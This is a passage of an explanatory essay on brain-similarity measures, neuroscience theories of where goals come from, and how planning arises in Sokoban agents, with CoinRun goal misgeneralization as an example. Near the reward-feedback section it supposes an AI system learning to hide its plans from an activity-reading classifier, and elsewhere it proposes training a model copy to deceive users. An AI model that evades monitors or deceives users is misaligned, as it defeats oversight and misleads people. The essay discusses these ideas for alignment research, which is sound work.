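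Running the red-cup test on looped and standard robots of equal skill would give more direct evidence about goals. Researchers would have to repeat it at several loop counts, because overthinking shows that the same weights can give different answers after different numbers of loops. Nobody has shown whether an agent's choice between the blue cup and the red ball would stay the same as the loop count changes.

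## What similarity between model and brain activity shows

Good behavior in a test can have many causes, so some researchers also look inside the model. They give people and models the same pictures or text and compare the resulting activity. They mostly measure people's brain activity with fMRI, which tracks blood flow in thousands of small cubes of brain tissue called voxels. Many papers call a close match "brain alignment", but a high score doesn't mean that the model does what its users intend. One might still hope that such a model would generalize as people do, and perhaps even share some of their values.

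### Two measures of brain similarity

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) compares distances. For every pair of stimuli, researchers calculate how different the two patterns of activity are in the brain, and then do the same for the model. The distance is often 1 minus the correlation between the two patterns, so 0 means the patterns match and 1 means they are unrelated. Suppose the stimuli are photographs of a cat, a dog and a car:

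| Pair | Distance in the brain | Distance in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Cat and dog | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Cat and car | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Dog and car | 0.8 | 0.9 |

The RSA score is the correlation between the two columns. If $b$ and $m$ are the brain and model distances, and $\bar b$ and $\bar m$ are their averages, then

$$r = \frac{\sum (b-\bar b)(m-\bar m)}{\sqrt{\sum (b-\bar b)^2 \, \sum (m-\bar m)^2}} = \frac{0.233}{\sqrt{0.287 \times 0.207}} \approx 0.96.$$

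The correlation is close to the maximum of 1 because, in both the brain and the model, the two animals are close together and the car is far from either. But the farthest pair is the cat and the car in the brain, and the dog and the car in the model. Some researchers correlate only the rank order of the distances, which would give a score of just 0.5 here.

The other main measure is linear prediction. For each voxel, researchers look for a weighted sum of the model's units that reproduces the voxel's response:

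$$\hat y = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n.$$

Here $x_1$ to $x_n$ are the activities of the model's units and $\hat y$ is the predicted response. The researchers choose the weights using some of the stimuli and test the predictions on others.

The two measures can give very different results for the same model. Suppose a voxel responds only to animals, and a model has two units:

| | Cat | Dog | Car |
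|---|---|---|---|
| Voxel | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Unit for a bright background | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Unit for animals | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Linear prediction achieves a perfect match by giving the background unit a weight of 0 and the animal unit a weight of 1. But the background unit dominates the distances between the model's patterns, so the cat ends up next to the car. With ordinary straight-line distances, the RSA score is about −0.5. A good linear prediction shows that the model has the information somewhere, even if that information plays a very small part in its activity. RSA is stricter, because the features that dominate in the brain have to dominate in the model too.

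Linear prediction can also miss a real match, so a low score does not prove that a model and a brain represent different things. A single unit in a network often responds to several unrelated features, and two copies of a network that start from different random weights can mix the same features in different ways. Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025), in *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, used sparse autoencoders to separate the mixed features, and linear prediction scores rose both between networks and between networks and human brains.

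### Many models tie for first place

Höfling and colleagues used both measures to compare 47 vision models with ten people's brains. They fitted the linear predictions on 1,000 videos and tested them on 102 others. They also measured how well one person's brain activity predicts another's, which gives a natural target for a model.

The best models reached or passed this target in almost every visual region when compared by linear prediction, but not when compared by RSA. A scan of one person is noisy and so predicts another person's scan poorly, while a model's activity has no such noise. Passing the target therefore doesn't mean that a model is more like a human brain than another human brain is. When the researchers averaged the scans of nine people and used the average to predict the tenth, the target was substantially higher.

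In most brain regions, several models were also effectively tied with the best one. Höfling and colleagues counted a model as tied if its average score fell within the range that the best model might have got with a different sample of people. Besides CLIP, the top scorers included V-JEPA 2, which learns from video, and a model that learns the three-dimensional layout of scenes.

To separate them, the researchers looked at how brain regions relate to one another. One person's V1 activity should closely match V1 activity in other people, and match regions further along the visual pathway less closely. Each region has its own profile of stronger and weaker matches, and these profiles were very consistent from person to person. If a layer of a model really resembled V1, it should have V1's profile too.

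Every model fell short of the brains on this test. V-JEPA 2 models had the highest ordinary scores, but their profiles were unlike those of most brain regions. They matched V1 and higher regions about equally well by linear prediction, which suggests that they contain many useful features and that a weighted sum of these can imitate almost any region. When Höfling and colleagues required a model to do well on both the score and the profile, most of the ties disappeared.

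The similar scores that Conwell and colleagues found for very different architectures are therefore weaker evidence that architecture hardly matters. The same goes for an older study, *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict Human Inferior Temporal Cortex Well*, which compared nine networks with 8 to 201 layers. The networks may have learned much the same thing, but a measure that can't distinguish V1 from a higher region might also fail to distinguish a feedforward network from one that processes images as the cortex does.

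### Do more capable models resemble the brain more?

Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment between Brains and AI*, used a third measure, related to RSA, to compare 630 models with brain scans of people looking at photographs. Models that did better on standard benchmarks tended to match the brain better, with a correlation of 0.89 for the 36 language models and 0.53 for the 594 vision models. In models that the team followed through training, brain similarity rose before performance did. The team suggests that models may need to develop brain-like representations before they become more capable.

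The correlation for language models is weaker evidence than it looks. The people in the scanner saw only photographs, while the models read captions, so the brain-similarity score mostly reflects knowledge of what tends to appear in a scene. The models also ranged from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, and size could improve both performance and brain similarity without either causing the other. The trend may not hold among the best vision models. *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models of inferotemporal visual cortex* (2023) reports the opposite trend for one region, and Höfling and colleagues also cite recent evidence that better performance no longer brings greater brain similarity.

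Brain similarity may rise first simply because models learn easy things before hard ones. *From Language to Cognition* (2025) followed language models of eight sizes through training. Their similarity to the brain's language network tracked their knowledge of linguistic rules more closely than their world knowledge and reasoning, which continued to improve. If this explanation is right, a high similarity score shows that a model has learned grammar, which every modern chatbot has.

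Brain similarity also seems to be a poor guide to changes in a model's behavior. Instruction tuning turns a model that continues text into an assistant that follows requests, and few training steps change behavior more. *Do Large Language Models Think Like the Brain?* (2025) compared 14 models and found that instruction tuning substantially raised brain similarity. But *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025), a review, cites a study in which making models larger raised brain similarity and instruction tuning did not. Shen and colleagues give one example in which further training raised both brain similarity and benchmark performance, and one in which it lowered both, so brain similarity may have been tracking ability rather than the change in behavior.

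Little evidence exists so far on reasoning models. *Brain alignment of reasoning and action representations from vision-language and action models* (2026) includes a preliminary comparison between a reasoning model and people playing video games. The model's activity matched the players' brain activity less well at the end of its written reasoning (correlation 0.012) than at its final answer (0.031). Both correlations are very weak, and the researchers don't know why they differ.

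### Making a language model less like the brain

If similarity to brain activity helps a model, removing that similarity should make the model perform worse. Merlin and Toneva (2026) tested this in *When Language Models Lose Their Mind*, using small versions of the language models BERT, GPT-2 and Llama. They used fMRI scans of eight people who had read a chapter of *Harry Potter* and six who had read stories from the storytelling program *The Moth Radio Hour*.

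For each model, Merlin and Toneva trained a linear network to predict the readers' brain activity from the model's activity. They then trained the model to make those predictions fail, while also training it to keep predicting the words of the text so that it wouldn't simply lose its ability to predict language.

Training of this kind could damage a model regardless of what the brain data contained. The researchers therefore trained control models in the same way, but shuffled the brain images so that they no longer matched the words. They compared a model trained on the unshuffled images with a control only if both predicted text about equally well and the control was clearly better at predicting brain activity.

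The comparison covered more than 200 language datasets. In one task, for example, a simple classifier has to tell from a model's activity that "the cucumber was hurled into the air" is correct and "the cucumber were hurled into the air" is not. The overall results were:

| Model | Trained with *Harry Potter* scans | Trained with *Moth* scans |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | Control significantly better | Control significantly better |
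| Llama | Control significantly better | Control significantly better |
| GPT-2 | Control better, but not significantly (p = 0.055) | Inconsistent |

The result for GPT-2 on the *Moth* stories may be weak because the training clearly reduced brain similarity for only three of the six readers.

Merlin and Toneva also trained models to predict brain activity better. These models beat the controls in all six combinations of model and dataset, and beat the original models, which had no extra training, in most but not all of them.

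This is better evidence than a correlation, because the researchers changed brain similarity and observed the effect. Merlin and Toneva conclude that a model needs brain similarity to keep its linguistic competence, but a narrower reading seems safer. People's brain activity while reading depends on the grammar and meaning of the words, so removing everything in a model that helps predict that activity also removes some information about grammar and meaning. The shuffled images used for the control model had no connection with the text, so removing information about them didn't require removing grammar or meaning. Removing information about another signal that depends on the text, such as a translator's choice of words, might do similar damage, and a control of that kind would show whether the effect is specific to brain activity.

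Training on brain data can also improve models' competence in other areas. In *Brain-Informed Fine-Tuning for Improved Multilingual Understanding in Language Models*, Negi, Oota and colleagues (2025) extended this training to recordings from bilingual people. In *Beyond representational alignment with brain-guided language models for robust reasoning*, Xiao, Du and Lin (2026) used scans of people solving deductive problems and found that these signals could directly improve language models.

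### Learning from human judgments and monkey neurons

People's judgments are much cheaper to collect than brain scans, and Google DeepMind used them for a similar purpose. In an "odd one out" task, a person or model sees three images and picks the one that doesn't belong. Shown a fox, a starfish and a cat, most people pick the starfish. *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do* (Lampinen and Greff, 2025) reports that most vision models pick the cat, because they rely more on superficial features such as background color and texture.

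A model's choice depends on which two images it represents as most similar. If $s_{ij}$ is the similarity of images $i$ and $j$, the probability that these two belong together is

$$p_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{e^{s_{12}} + e^{s_{13}} + e^{s_{23}}}.$$

Suppose a model's similarity scores are 2 for the fox and the starfish, 1 for the fox and the cat, and 0 for the cat and the starfish. The model then pairs the fox with the starfish 67% of the time, which leaves the cat as the odd one out.

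Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024) changed this in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*. Existing human judgments covered too few images to retrain a large model, so they first adjusted a "teacher" model to imitate those judgments. The teacher then produced millions of human-like answers about a much larger collection of images, and the team trained other models until their probabilities matched the teacher's.

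The result was tested against new judgments from 473 people. On triplets from broadly different categories, where guessing would be right a third of the time, the original models agreed with the majority of people in 36% to 57% of cases and the retrained models in 66% to 69%. The average person agreed with the majority of the others in 62%. The retrained models were also less certain about the triplets that took people longest to answer.

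The models generalized better too. When they had to learn new categories from one example each, accuracy improved in 32 of 40 comparisons. On a set of natural photographs that models tend to misclassify, accuracy rose by up to 9.5 percentage points. One of the original models had represented lizards as similar to some plants and fruits because of their color, texture or background. After the training, it represented lizards as similar to other animals.

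This supports the hope of Mineault and colleagues that human-like representations make vision more reliable. It also supports the view that training matters more than architecture, because Muttenthaler and colleagues did not change the architectures, yet models that had represented images very differently became much more alike. They warn, however, that human judgment "is full of flaws", so a perfect match with people may not always be desirable.

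Researchers at MIT and IBM trained a network both to recognize objects and to make one of its layers respond like neurons in the inferotemporal cortex (IT) of monkeys, according to a 2023 article from MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences. The layer also came to match IT better in a monkey whose recordings the team hadn't used in training. The network's successes and failures became more like people's, and it resisted adversarial attacks better than a similar network without the neural data, though stronger attacks still fooled it.

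The reverse doesn't seem to hold, because a network can become robust without becoming brain-like. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) found that nine adversarially trained networks were no more similar to monkey V4 and IT than ordinary networks were, even though they had become much less similar to ordinary networks. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) makes a related point about how networks categorize objects. Developers therefore have at least two ways to make a network robust, and people can't necessarily predict a robust network's mistakes.

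### Brain scans of moral judgments

None of these interventions involved values. The one direct attempt to use brain data for moral reasoning is by Karpov, Cho and colleagues (2024), in *Inducing Human-like Biases in Moral Reasoning Language Models*. They used fMRI scans of people who read short stories about moral, immoral and neutral actions and rated each action on a four-point scale. The team trained several language models on the scans, on a standard set of moral questions called ETHICS, or on both. They then measured how well the models' activity predicted brain activity they had held back from training:

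| Model | Brain similarity before | After training on ETHICS and scans |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 0.217 | 0.213 |
| RoBERTa-large | 0.173 | 0.156 |
| DeBERTa | 0.271 | 0.273 |

The changes are tiny compared with the spread of the scores, which had a standard deviation of about 0.1. Changing the order of training on the scans and the questions didn't help. The models matched regions linked to moral reasoning no better than visual regions, which the team had included as a control because they expected no improvement there. Adding scans to the ETHICS training also didn't consistently improve accuracy on the moral questions.

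The training didn't make the models more brain-like, so the experiment couldn't test whether more brain-like models are more moral. It shows only that the method failed with this amount of data. Karpov and colleagues call for larger datasets on moral reasoning, but no one appears to have repeated the experiment with one. The deductive reasoning study by Xiao and colleagues suggests that brain data can improve reasoning, which makes another attempt more worthwhile, though it doesn't show that the same would work for moral judgments.

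Even a success would have been hard to interpret, because the people in the scanner were judging what others had done, not deciding what to do themselves. An embezzler may agree that embezzlement is wrong, and her brain may represent that wrongness normally while she embezzles.

### From seeing the world alike to wanting the same things

There is a reasonable argument that human-like representations help a system learn human values. *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values* (Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths, 2023) describes a hypothetical robot assistant that learns from a person's reactions. If the robot steals candy and the person objects, it should also avoid other kinds of theft without having to try them first.

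In the simplest version of their mathematical model, the robot has feedback on only one action. It predicts the value of a new action by multiplying that feedback by the similarity between the two actions. Suppose stealing candy gets a score of −1. The similarities below are invented for illustration:

| New action | Robot that groups actions as people do | Robot that groups actions by the object involved |
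|---|---|---|
| Steal a wallet | 0.9 × (−1) = −0.9 | 0.2 × (−1) = −0.2 |
| Buy candy | 0.2 × (−1) = −0.2 | 0.9 × (−1) = −0.9 |

The first robot has learned not to steal. The second has learned to stay away from candy, and might well take the wallet.

Wynn and colleagues tested the idea in simulations. They gave learning programs similarity judgments taken from various language models and rewarded the programs according to people's ratings of the actions they chose. Programs whose similarity judgments were closer to people's took fewer harmful actions, learned faster, and were better at judging new actions. This held for ten aspects of human values, including honesty and fairness.

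The same reasoning applies to the red-cup kitchen. A robot that represents a blue cup as very similar to a red one, and a red ball as quite different, is more likely to bring the blue cup when the objects change. Human-like representations could reduce goal misgeneralization when the reward is right but the training data is ambiguous. Making representations more human-like, if architecture does so, is one way it could affect a system's goals.

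But the representations don't determine what the robot finds rewarding. If someone rewards it with +1 for stealing candy, the human-like robot predicts +0.9 for stealing a wallet. It learns to be a thief as quickly as it would have learned to be honest. This is true of the full model too, in which the predicted values for new actions are

$$\hat y = K_*^{\top} K^{-1} y.$$

The matrices $K_*$ and $K$ contain only similarities between actions, and $y$ contains the feedback. Flipping the sign of every number in $y$ flips the sign of every prediction, however human-like the similarities are. Wynn and colleagues accordingly describe human-like representations as "helpful (although not sufficient)".

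Most brain similarity scores are even less directly related to a person's goals than these ratings are, since they are based on brain activity recorded while people look at pictures or read stories. A thief and a guard looking at the same unlocked safe probably have similar activity in their visual cortex. Shen and colleagues found that language models matched "limbic" regions, which are often associated with emotion and motivation, particularly well. But the people scanned were only looking at photographs, and Shen and colleagues interpret the match as a sign of abstract concepts, not of shared motives.

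Language models represent a good deal of human morality. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) cites work in which researchers used a simple linear probe to read basic moral categories from a model's activity. It also cites evidence of "moral hypocrisy", in which a model's judgments about particular cases don't fit the principles it endorses. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026), which studied 13 leading models, proposes that models learn the language of mature moral reasoning from training without the development that normally underlies it in people. If this hypothesis is right, a model could do well on a test of moral representation and badly on a test of conduct.

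Researchers could test whether brain similarity reveals anything about a model's goals. They could train two copies of one model, rewarding one for telling users the truth and the other for deceiving them convincingly, and then compare each copy's activity with the same brain scans. A skilled liar has to keep track of the truth and of what its listener believes, so the two copies might well get nearly the same similarity score.

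## Where goals come from in brains and in trained networks

We can learn little from brain similarity scores about where a person's or a model's goals come from. According to one theory of the brain, people's goals come mostly from outside the cortex. If so, the cortex's loops and feedback connections affect how well a person pursues a goal more than which goal she has. Researchers can partly test this idea in artificial networks by training recurrent and feedforward agents on the same reward and looking inside both.

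### A learner and its teacher

Byrnes's theory, which Marblestone presents sympathetically in his Asterisk essay, divides the brain into two systems. One, the learning subsystem, consists mainly of the cortex, the hippocampus, the cerebellum and the striatum, a deep brain structure that helps select actions. This subsystem does little of use at birth, but over a lifetime it builds a model of the world, makes plans and predicts how they will turn out.

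The steering subsystem consists mainly of the brainstem and the hypothalamus, a small region at the base of the brain that helps control hunger, body temperature and hormones. Its rules are mostly innate. It runs the reflexes an animal needs from birth, and it sends the rewards and other signals that train the learning subsystem. It also does some sensory processing of its own. The superior colliculus, for example, picks out motion, faces and threats before the cortex has finished processing a scene, and it does this even in infants whose cortex has not yet learned to recognize faces.

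Survival and reproduction couldn't be an animal's only rewards, because an animal can't learn from its own death. Marblestone describes more immediate rewards, for things like food, warmth, play and exploration, which differ between species. Beavers might find it rewarding to pick up sticks, while human babies pay special attention to faces and voices. He argues that people learn to deceive each other and squirrels learn to bury nuts even though their learning subsystems have largely the same structure.

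If this is right, the cortex's feedback connections are part of the learner. They might help a squirrel find its nuts again or a person keep a lie consistent, but they wouldn't explain why the squirrel cares about nuts or the person cares about her reputation.

### How an instinct could attach to a learned idea

Marblestone imagines making an embarrassing mistake in front of a scientist he admires. The shame he would feel comes largely from the steering subsystem, which has no representation of a scientist. The genome can't specify which of his neurons will represent "scientist I admire", because he learns that idea during his life. So how could an innate circuit respond to it?

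Byrnes proposes a set of circuits called thought assessors, which he expects to find mostly in and around the striatum. Each one learns to use activity in the learning subsystem to predict a single signal from the steering subsystem. One might predict goosebumps, another crying, and another how rewarding a thought will be overall. He thinks there may be hundreds or thousands of them.

A very simple learning rule could train such a circuit. Let $x_i$ be the activity of input neuron $i$ and $w_i$ the strength of its connection to the assessor. Let $s$ be 1 when the innate signal occurs and 0 when it doesn't. The assessor's prediction and the change in each connection are then

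$$p = \sum_i w_i x_i, \qquad \Delta w_i = \eta\,(s - p)\,x_i,$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate.

Suppose a baby laughs whenever her father plays peekaboo. One input neuron responds to his grin and another to the nursery wallpaper, which she also sees at quiet times when she isn't laughing. If both connections start at zero and $\eta$ is 0.5, they change as follows:

| After | Connection from "grin" | Connection from "wallpaper" |
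|---|---|---|
| First game | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| First quiet time | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Second game | 0.63 | 0.38 |
| Second quiet time | 0.63 | 0.19 |
| Many of each | 1 | 0 |

The prediction of laughter ends up depending on the grin, not the wallpaper. The steering subsystem receives only this prediction, so it can react to the grin without a concept of a grin. Years later, the neurons that represent a friend's teasing tone could become linked to the same prediction.

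### Laughter as a test case

Laughter is one of the theory's most developed examples. Many biologists think laughter evolved as a signal of play, like a dog's play bow, which shows a playmate that a fight isn't serious. In Marblestone's account, circuits in the hypothalamus trigger laughter when an animal detects mild signs of danger, such as a tickle, but has no other reason to think it is in danger. As a child grows up, the thought assessor for laughter learns to recognize the same mixture of danger and safety in more abstract situations, such as an awkward remark among friends. Each laugh also trains the learning subsystem to treat what led to it as playful or friendly.

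In *A Theory of Laughter*, Byrnes reduces the innate rule to two conditions: some evidence that the stakes are high, and stronger evidence that they are low. This would explain why people laugh when a friend tickles them but scream when an attacker grabs them in the same place. He arrived at the rule by introspection. An earlier version had a third condition, evidence that other people are present, which he dropped partly because a reader with autism found it didn't fit their experience.

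Marblestone writes that researchers have found the laughter circuits in rats by tickling them. Researchers have located a laughter area in the periaqueductal gray, part of the brainstem, but Byrnes could not identify the neurons that would combine his two conditions and suspects that nobody has studied them yet. Gresham College describes the periaqueductal gray as one of the areas that coordinate the physical act of laughing. Researchers have therefore probably found the circuitry that carries out a laugh, but the circuit that determines when a laugh occurs is still a conjecture.

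Byrnes also cites experiments in which rats still played much as intact rats do after surgeons removed their cortex. This is fairly direct evidence that at least one social drive doesn't need the cortex or its feedback connections. It doesn't show where more complicated human motives come from.

### Evidence from mice, songbirds and flies

Marblestone supports the wider theory with findings from several species. In 2023, Fei Chen and colleagues reported that the mouse hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem contain a disproportionate number of the brain's cell types. We would expect this if evolution had put many specific rules there and left the cortex fairly general. But these regions also help control functions such as breathing and body temperature, which might require many cell types even if the regions don't train the cortex.

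Catherine Dulac's lab at Harvard identified circuits in the mouse hypothalamus that make isolation unpleasant and lead the animal to seek company. David Anderson's lab at Caltech found other hypothalamic neurons that help control mating. These findings are good evidence that some social motives depend on the steering subsystem. They don't show that thought assessors exist, because a mouse could miss company without having learned any abstract ideas.

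The songbird evidence bears more directly on thought assessors. A young bird memorizes the song of an older tutor and then practices thousands of times. Some of its dopamine neurons signal whether each note came out closer to the tutor's version or further from it. The reward therefore depends on a learned memory, which no innate circuit could contain in advance. When the bird sings to a potential mate, the same circuits suppress the error signals, so it performs the song without revising it. This shows that a brain can reward itself according to something it has learned, although matching a sound to a memory is much simpler than recognizing an injustice.

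Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, which send signals to different compartments of the fly's main center for associative learning. This fits the idea that a brain has many separate training signals instead of a single reward. Marblestone acknowledges that Byrnes has not fully worked out how thought assessors fit into the brain's anatomy or how particular social instincts work, and that testing the theory might take very large brain-mapping projects.

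Whether copying the cortex would also copy human goals may depend on how much of the cortex's structure is innate, which is disputed. Byrnes believes that the cortex learns almost everything from scratch. In *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, he says that O'Reilly, who built the recurrent vision model, would probably agree. Evolutionary psychologists such as Steven Pinker and Leda Cosmides would probably disagree, because they think evolution built specialized modules into the cortex. If they are right, some human motives may depend on innate cortical structure, and an AI system that copied this structure closely might inherit part of them.

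Byrnes replies that if programmers permanently set MuZero's reward to zero, it would act at random forever and never start fighting for justice. This supports the claim that a planner needs some source of preferences, but it leaves open whether evolution put part of that source in the cortex. His stronger argument is that kind motives seem to have the same sort of origin as hostile ones, because researchers have found small groups of cells in the rodent hypothalamus that control parenting and sociability, just as they have for aggression.

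### A feedback loop that runs through reward

Byrnes's theory includes a feedback loop that would shape goals, separate from the one between higher and lower areas of the cortex. In this loop, thoughts in the learning subsystem affect the thought assessors, whose predictions affect the steering subsystem, which sends back rewards. An animal's reward therefore depends on what it is thinking as well as on what happens to it.

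An accountant who considers taking a client's money may feel guilty at the idea alone and drop it before acting. An AI agent whose reward function checks only the account balance would get no such signal from considering the theft. If it took the money, it would lose reward only when the balance check detected the theft.

This difference between brains and AI systems could matter a good deal for alignment, and it doesn't require a recurrent architecture. Engineers could train a classifier to read a transformer's activity and let its output contribute to the reward. It is unclear how well this would work. A system under pressure to earn reward might learn to represent its plans in ways the classifier didn't recognize, much as people often escape guilt by redescribing what they are doing, for example by calling a theft a loan. Marblestone warns that even a perfect understanding of how the human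 brain steers itself might not generalize to steering a superintelligence.

### Why people differ in empathy

Healthy human brains all have a cortex full of feedback connections, yet people differ widely in how much they care about others. People with psychopathy often cheat and exploit others without remorse, and some are socially skilled. So a human-like cortex isn't enough to produce concern for other people, though that concern might still require feedback along with something else.

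One recent theory is that psychopathic behavior stems from differences in how the brain regulates the body. *What if psychopathic behavior stems from a surprisingly basic physical glitch?* (Dolan, 2026) describes a review by Philip Deming and Clare Shaffer of more than 20 years of brain-scanning studies. The studies repeatedly found differences in a system that senses and regulates the heart, lungs and other organs and extends from the brainstem to large networks in the cortex. People with psychopathy also often show smaller changes in heart rate and sweating when they expect a mild electric shock, and a weaker hormonal response to stress.

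These findings would make sense on Byrnes's theory. If a child had little bodily reaction to seeing someone in pain, the child's thought assessors would have little to learn from, and the idea of hurting someone might never come to feel bad.

Other findings fit the theory less neatly. Deming and Shaffer report signs of damage in nerve pathways that link emotional centers with areas involved in decisions, and weaker communication between the cortex and the amygdala, a structure important for fear. Byrnes counts both the cortex and the amygdala as parts of the learning subsystem, so the fault may not lie in the steering subsystem. Damaged pathways also change the brain's wiring, so people's cortical architectures are only approximately the same. These findings could also support the view that wiring matters for goals, though they concern long-distance connections in general, not feedback in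 particular.

The scans are weak evidence for any of these explanations. Deming told Dolan that studies usually fail to replicate one another, and that one may find lower activity in a region where the next finds higher. Scans of adults also can't show whether a difference in the brain caused the behavior or developed along with it. Experiments that change the body's signals would be more informative. Deming suggests, for example, altering a person's heart and lung activity to see whether this changes how they process social information.

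### Plans in a network without a built-in planner

Researchers can intervene much more freely in artificial networks than in brains. Some of the most detailed work on how a recurrent network pursues a goal uses Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player pushes four boxes onto four target squares. The player can't pull boxes, so pushing one into a corner can make the puzzle unsolvable.

Two teams studied agents built on the same small network with three recurrent layers. The network runs these layers three times before each move, and the last layer's output feeds back into the first. Unlike MuZero, it has no built-in model of the game and no procedure for searching through moves. One team's agent earned 1 point for pushing a box onto a target and 10 for finishing the level, and lost 1 for pushing a box off a target and 0.1 for every step.

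*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) looked for plans inside a model-free agent trained to push boxes onto targets. The researchers trained probes to predict, from the network's activity at a single square of the board, whether the agent would later push a box off that square, and in which direction. These probes did far better than probes given only the board. When the researchers drew all the predictions on the board as arrows, the arrows tended to join up into routes from boxes to targets.

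A probe can find information that a network never uses, so Bush and colleagues also changed the agent's plans. They built levels with a short route and a long one, then altered the network's activity so that it represented the short route as one the agent would never take and the start of the long route as part of its plan. The figures below show how often the agent then solved the level by the long route.

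| Layer changed | Agent walks the long way | Agent pushes a box the long way | Same changes with random patterns |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 95% | 56% | 34% and 32% |
| Second | 90% | 73% | 30% and 31% |
| Third | 99% | 81% | 28% and 4% |

This is strong evidence that the plans guide the agent's actions. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) reported similar results on standard levels that demand long-term planning. The researchers' probe predicted at least 90% of box moves 50 steps ahead. Changing the plan at a box's square sent the box in the chosen direction about half the time. Many of the failures involved directions that would have left the box stuck, and the researchers could usually redirect the box in at least one direction that didn't.

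The agent's solve rate also rose by 4.7% when Taufeeque and colleagues froze the game for six steps before the first move. (A later paper from the group attributes the same gain to showing the network the opening position ten times.) The plan grew longer and more accurate during the pause. On levels that the agent could solve only with the pause, it pushed the first box onto a target about four steps too early without it. In Bush and colleagues' agent, the ability to benefit from extra time developed during training along with the plans.

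Extra time can even change which goal an agent seems to have. Suppose an agent rushes three boxes onto targets and traps the fourth. It earns 3 points but loses 12 over the 120 steps allowed, so it scores −9. An agent that finishes the level in 30 steps scores 4 + 10 − 3 = 11. Someone who saw only the first game might conclude that the agent cared about getting any box onto a target quickly. But if the same network finished the level after a short pause, an incomplete plan would better explain the first game.

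### How the plan grows, and where the goal enters

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of how the network builds a plan. The network stores future moves in particular channels, each a grid of numbers that matches the board. If a box reaches a square where the "right" channel is active, the agent will push it to the right.

1. Layers that read the image activate a few squares next to the boxes and targets.
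2. Recurrent connections extend these into paths, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets.
3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values, which spread back along a blocked path and erase its last few steps, so that another route can form.
4. Where two paths conflict, the stronger one suppresses the weaker.

Erasing the memory in the 59 channels that hold paths reduced the solve rate by 57.6%, compared with only 10.5% for the 37 other channels.

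Reward alone led a network to develop something that works much like a planner. Researchers disagree about how close the resemblance is. Bush and colleagues saw signs that the agent evaluates plans and revises bad ones. Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) found no evidence that it compares the values of several complete plans, though they had low confidence in this conclusion.

Even a complete account of how the agent plans wouldn't show which goal it learned. The targets are pink squares, and in training a box on a pink square always earned a reward. We therefore can't tell from a probe that shows a box heading for a pink square what the agent would do if color no longer predicted reward. The mechanism does suggest where the goal enters. The layers that read the image supply the starting points for paths, and the recurrent connections extend the paths from there. If training had made the image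 layers respond to doorways, the same recurrent connections would presumably plan routes to doorways, so recurrence in this small network seems to do more to carry out the goal than to determine it.

### The coin at the end of the level

Training can leave open which goal a system learns. In the best-known example of goal misgeneralization, Langosco et al. (2022) trained an agent to play the video game CoinRun, rewarding it for reaching a coin that was always at the far right end of the level. When they moved the coin elsewhere, the agent usually ran past it to the end, still avoiding obstacles skillfully. It had learned something closer to "go to the end of the level" than "get the coin".

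The researchers then trained agents with the coin placed randomly in a small share of the levels, and these agents ignored the coin much less often. As with the red cups, a few examples that separated the two goals had a large effect.

Changing the training levels changed the goal the agent learned, even though its architecture stayed the same, which supports the view that training matters more. But in the original levels, running to the end and getting the coin earned the same reward, so something other than the reward must have favored running to the end. The network's inductive bias is an obvious candidate, since moving right may be easier to learn than finding a coin. Because the comparison didn't vary the architecture, it can't show whether a recurrent agent would have been more likely to pursue the coin.

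### Recurrent and feedforward agents with the same reward

In their 2024 Sokoban paper, Taufeeque and colleagues compared a recurrent network with a feedforward one trained on the same levels, with the same reward and for the same number of steps.

| | Recurrent | Feedforward |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 1.29 million | 3.07 million |
| Ordinary levels solved | 99.3% | 97.9% |
| Medium levels solved | 76.6% | 59.4% |

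Probes found long plans in the feedforward network too, so planning doesn't require recurrence. The feedforward network builds a new plan, layer by layer, at every move, while the recurrent network keeps its plan and improves it. This probably helps explain the recurrent network's advantage on harder levels. However, the comparison concerns skill, since training rewarded both agents for the same unambiguous task and neither had to choose between two goals that had always gone together.

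The recurrent agent learned one habit that the feedforward agent had no reason to learn. Early in a level, it sometimes walks in a circle without touching a box, although it loses 0.1 points with every step. Taufeeque and colleagues think it does this to gain time to plan. Its plan improved about 60% faster per step during these circles than at other times, and a six-step pause at the start eliminated about 75% of the early circles. When they retrained the agent with a smaller penalty for standing still than for moving, it often stood still instead.

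Here the architecture changed what the agent tried to do along the way, even though the reward was the same. Walking in circles helps only a network that can carry a plan from one step to the next. In a more capable system, the same incentive might lead to delaying a decision or using more computing power. A transformer that reasons in text can have this incentive too, even without recurrent layers, because it can benefit from writing for longer before it acts.
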